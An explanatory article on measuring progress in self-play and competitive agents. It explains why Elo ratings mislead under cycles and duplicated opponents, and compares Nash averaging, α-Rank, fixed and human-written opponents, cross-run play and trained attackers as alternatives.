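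Suppose each player has an attack score and a defence score. A match compares only the skill on which the two players' scores are closer, and the player with the higher score wins. Player A, with attack 7 and defence 8, loses to player B, with attack 2 and defence 9, because they are closer on defence. B loses to player C, with attack 4 and defence 6, because they are closer on attack. Each new player beats the one before it, but the total of the two scores falls from 15 to 11 to 10. A also beats C, so training could cycle through these three players forever.

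An agent's rating can keep rising while the agent cycles through the same three strategies. If a program rates each version only by its games against the previous one, and each version wins 64% of them, the rating rises by about 100 Elo points per version. After three steps the agent has returned to its original strategy, but its rating is about 300 points higher.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

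Playing every version against every other avoids that particular mistake, but Elo has a more basic limitation. It gives each player $i$ a single number $r_i$ and forecasts the probability that $i$ beats $j$ as

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

After each game, the winner gains $\eta(1-\hat p)$ points and the loser loses the same number, where $\hat p$ is the forecast probability of that win and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. With $\eta = 32$, beating an equal opponent gains 16 points and beating one rated 200 points higher gains about 24. Arpad Elo designed the system for chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that it is now widely used, including to rank language models on the website Chatbot Arena.

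*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that if every pair of players plays equally often, Elo ratings stop changing on average once each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The ratings therefore reflect how much a player wins in total, but not which opponents it beats.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every player wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating. Elo therefore forecasts 50% for every match, which is wrong by 40 percentage points.

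Adding an exact copy of C, which wins half its games against the original, gives A two opponents that usually beat it and gives B two that it usually beats.

| Player | Average score before | Average score with the copy | Elo relative to C with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.37 | −72 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.63 | +72 |
| C (each copy) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

No player has learned anything, but B now leads A by 144 points. Under Elo, that lead implies that B will beat A about 70% of the time, but A wins 90% of their games. Opponent pools are especially prone to this problem because a program that saves the learner at regular intervals fills its pool with near-copies. A player's rating then depends partly on how often the program saved the opponents that player beats.

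Cycles also occur between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, and at another Go program, Zen. The table gives the first player's chance of winning.

| Match | Actual result | Elo forecast | Extended Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
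| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo's forecasts had the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The extended version gives each player two extra numbers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, to represent its style. It adds $c_{i1}c_{j2}-c_{i2}c_{j1}$ to the difference between the ratings of $i$ and $j$ before calculating the forecast. Swapping the players reverses the sign of this term, so it can represent a cycle. The forecasts improve, but each player now has three numbers, and there may be no meaningful way to say which player is best.

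### Making copies count once

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, a way to rate agents that gives the same ratings even if the pool contains copies of some agents. It uses a game in which two players each pick an agent from the pool. Each player's payoff is the log-odds that their agent beats the other's, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that their agent wins. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of agents that no single agent beats on average, much like the mixtures from which PSRO draws training opponents. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly across agents. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against the mixture.

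In the cycle of three, each agent makes up a third of the mixture and has a rating of zero. When the copy of C joins, C and its copy split C's third into a sixth each, and every rating stays at zero.

Nash averaging removes the false lead but doesn't measure progress. No agent in the pool can, by definition, beat the equilibrium mixture, so no rating can be above zero. An agent could improve greatly during training while its rating stayed at zero. Nash averaging can still usefully reveal that something already in the pool beats the newest agent.

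The ratings can also jump when results barely change. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 82% of the time, while A and C are almost level. If C has a tiny advantage over A, the three form a cycle and all have a rating of zero. If A has the tiny advantage, it beats everyone, so it becomes the entire mixture. B's rating then drops to −1.5, its log-odds against A alone. Changing A's win rate against C by a fraction of a percentage point therefore moves B from joint first to last, although B's own results haven't changed.

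The method also depends on which agents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that it can't detect a difference that no agent in the pool reveals. KataGo would have had a high rating in a pool of ordinary Go programs, because none of them exploited its weakness to ring attacks.

Nash averaging works for tasks as well as opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players and 54 Atari games, human performance tied with the best agents. They concluded that the usual set of games favours current agents and has too few that test specifically human skills. But *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks, however much data is available, and that users can't give important tasks more weight. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), which proposes an alternative, versions of Nash averaging for games with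 more than two players don't guarantee that adding copies leaves the other ratings unchanged.

### Ranking by survival

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, replaced the equilibrium with a model of evolution. Imagine a population of $m$ players who all use the same agent. From time to time, one player switches to another agent at random. Players then copy one another, favouring agents with better results, until the new agent has either taken over or disappeared. If it earns $\Delta$ more per game than the old one, it takes over with probability

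$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}}$$

where $\alpha$ determines how strongly results influence copying. If the two agents do equally well, the probability is $1/m$. An agent's rank depends on the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

In rock-paper-scissors with 50 players and $\alpha = 0.1$, a single paper player takes over a population of rock players about 18% of the time. A single scissors player does so about once in 100,000 attempts. The population therefore moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, spending a third of its time on each. All three strategies get the same rank, and the transitions show the cycle, which an Elo table would not.

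Unlike Nash averaging, α-Rank was designed for games with any number of players, including those that are not zero-sum, but it is still sensitive to copies. In the earlier example with two copies of C, α-Rank with a high $\alpha$ gives A 20% of the time, B 40% and each copy of C 20%. A lasts half as long as before because either copy of C can replace it, so B again comes first only because C was duplicated.

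Both methods analyse results from within the pool, so neither can show whether the whole pool has improved. Showing that requires comparing the pool with something outside it.

### Opponents that stay the same

The simplest outside standard is a set of opponents that never change. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) used three hand-written programs for this purpose in a game between two teams of five fighters with different abilities. They trained agents with six learning methods. During training, 60% of an agent's games were against its current self, 20% were against recent copies, and the rest were against fixed opponents, including two of the three hand-written programs.

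After 40 million game steps, every learned agent still lost to the hand-written programs on points. After 250 million, the strongest agent won 579 of 600 games against them. Games against its current self would have come out even at both stages, so they would not have shown any of this improvement.

The final games took place on five maps that the researchers had not used to train or select agents. The opponents were a less strict test, because two of the three programs had played a part in training, and the researchers had used the third program's games to help choose which saved version of each agent to enter.

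Results against a single fixed opponent can be misleading. Hawili and colleagues mention an agent in Google Research Football that learned to beat a frozen earlier agent but played poorly against the game's built-in bot. Their own tournament therefore uses nine entrants, and a newcomer replaces the weakest if it ranks higher. The entrants' average rating is always 1,200, so an unchanged agent's rating will fall as stronger entrants arrive. Comparing ratings from different months would require keeping some of the same opponents throughout.

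They also built eight positions in which a team is about to lose but has 5 to 10 steps to win against a fixed program. They checked that each position has a winning sequence. The nine entrants won only 23 of 18,432 attempts, and none did significantly better than random play in any position. The ranking correctly showed who beat whom, but even the tournament's winner hadn't learned to solve these positions.

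An expert who had designed the game and had unlimited time for each move also beat the top-rated agent in all three games, by 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. The agent therefore still had plenty of room to improve despite its large lead within the field, though with those advantages on the expert's side, the result doesn't show how a typical player would do.

### Tests against programs written by people

Human-written opponents are a useful outside standard because they did not come from the agent's training process. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used them to test programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs share the memory of a simulated computer and compete to crash each other and be the last one running. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the programs being tested, and an evolutionary search kept those that did best.

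In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or drew. But each evolved program beat or drew with only 27.9% of them on average. Each had learned mainly to beat the opponent it trained against, so its success in training would have greatly overstated its general strength.

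In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues used self-play. In each round, they searched for a program that could beat the winners of earlier rounds, then added the result to that group. Scores within a run can't be compared between rounds because the opponents change, so they tested each winner in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written programs. On average across 96 runs, winners beat or drew with a larger share of these programs as the rounds went on.

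The researchers also varied how many earlier winners each new program had to face. Using the last ten winners instead of only the latest cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. But results against human programs improved even when each new program faced only the latest winner. Agents can therefore cycle to some extent and still improve overall, and the number of cycles within the pool can't show whether they have.

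In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) more directly compared ratings within a pool with results against programs written by people. Eight language models repeatedly edited programs that competed in six games, including Core War and RobotRumble, where each program controls a team of robots on a grid. The models didn't train on the results, but each could read the logs of earlier rounds when revising its program. Yang and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from 1,680 tournaments between pairs of models.

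Models then climbed a ladder of human-written programs, ordered from weakest to strongest. A model played seven rounds against each program, revising its own program as it went, and moved up only if it did well enough. The table gives the position of the strongest program each model beat in its best of five attempts, so a higher number is better.

| Model | Core War: Elo | Core War: ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble: Elo | RobotRumble: ladder (of 58) |
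|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,641 | 205 | 1,423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1,199 | 201 | 1,293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,043 | 233 | 1,044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1,092 | 57 |

GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models but climbed the furthest of these four in both games. The two kinds of ranking, which Yang and colleagues call "broadly consistent", have a rank correlation of −0.8 for these four models in both games, where −1 would be a complete reversal. With only four models, that could easily be chance.

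The tests also differ in ways that could explain some of the disagreement. A model's climb ends at the first program it fails to get past, so a strong model can be stopped by one opponent it happens to play badly against. Counting only the best of five attempts favours models whose results vary widely. The human programs on the ladder don't change, whereas a rival model keeps revising its program. The editing software is probably not the reason for the disagreement, because when Yang and colleagues gave three of the models different software for editing code, the models' positions moved by two places at most.

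Both rankings can be right, because a model's Elo rating depends on how well it does against the other seven models, while a ladder tests whether it can get past a long series of fixed programs. None of these models reached the top of either ladder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest overall rating, also won no rounds against an expert's program. Newer models may do better, but the high rating alone would not have revealed this gap.

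### Swapping opponents and training attackers

A new game may have no human-written programs to test against, but agents from separate training runs can be tested against each other. Suppose the cats in each of two runs catch half the mice from their own run. If the first run's cats catch 80% of the second run's mice, while the second run's cats catch only 30% of the first run's mice, the first run has produced better cats and better mice, which the even scores within each run didn't show.

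Anne and colleagues used tournaments of this kind to compare versions of their method in Pong, the cat-and-mouse game and a game with several pursuers and evaders. Swapping opponents between runs also reveals habits that work only with familiar opponents, as Lanctot and colleagues found in laser tag. But agents from two runs of the same method can share a weakness, and their matches won't reveal it if neither agent exploits it.

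A freshly trained attacker, like those that beat KataGo, is better suited to finding such a weakness and gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. To measure progress, researchers would need to attack every saved version with the same method and amount of compute. Otherwise a later version might look more exploitable only because its attacker trained for longer.

An agent that cycled through rock, paper and scissors would fail this test, however high its rating. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a longer or differently designed attack might succeed. Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee a good record against ordinary opponents, so an evaluation should include them as well as attackers.

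### Which test detects which failure?

The first four tests in the table mostly need stored agents and extra games. Matches between separate runs need at least two full training runs, and attackers must be trained separately.

| Possible failure | Test that can detect it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides get worse together, or stop improving | Play several fixed opponents that had no part in training or in choosing the agent | Weaknesses that these opponents don't exploit |
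| The agent cycles or forgets old skills | Play the newest version against every saved one and check its lowest win rate as well as its average | Weaknesses that every version shares |
| One side wins so often that the other has nothing to learn from | Check how often games end the same way, then test both sides against opponents of different strengths | Slow progress that appears only after many games |
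| Copies in the pool distort the ratings | Remove near-copies and recalculate, or use Nash averaging in two-player games | Whether the whole pool has improved |
| The agent's habits work only with its training partners | Swap opponents or partners between separate runs | Habits and weaknesses common to all the runs |
| The agent has a weakness that no pool member exploits | Freeze the agent and train a new attacker against it | Attacks that need more computing or a different method |
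| The agent wins games but lacks the skill its designers wanted | Give it new tasks with known solutions, such as positions with a verified winning sequence | Skills that the tasks don't require |
| A judge's scores rise while accuracy doesn't | Compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers that neither the judge nor the agent has seen | Errors on open-ended tasks with no answer key |
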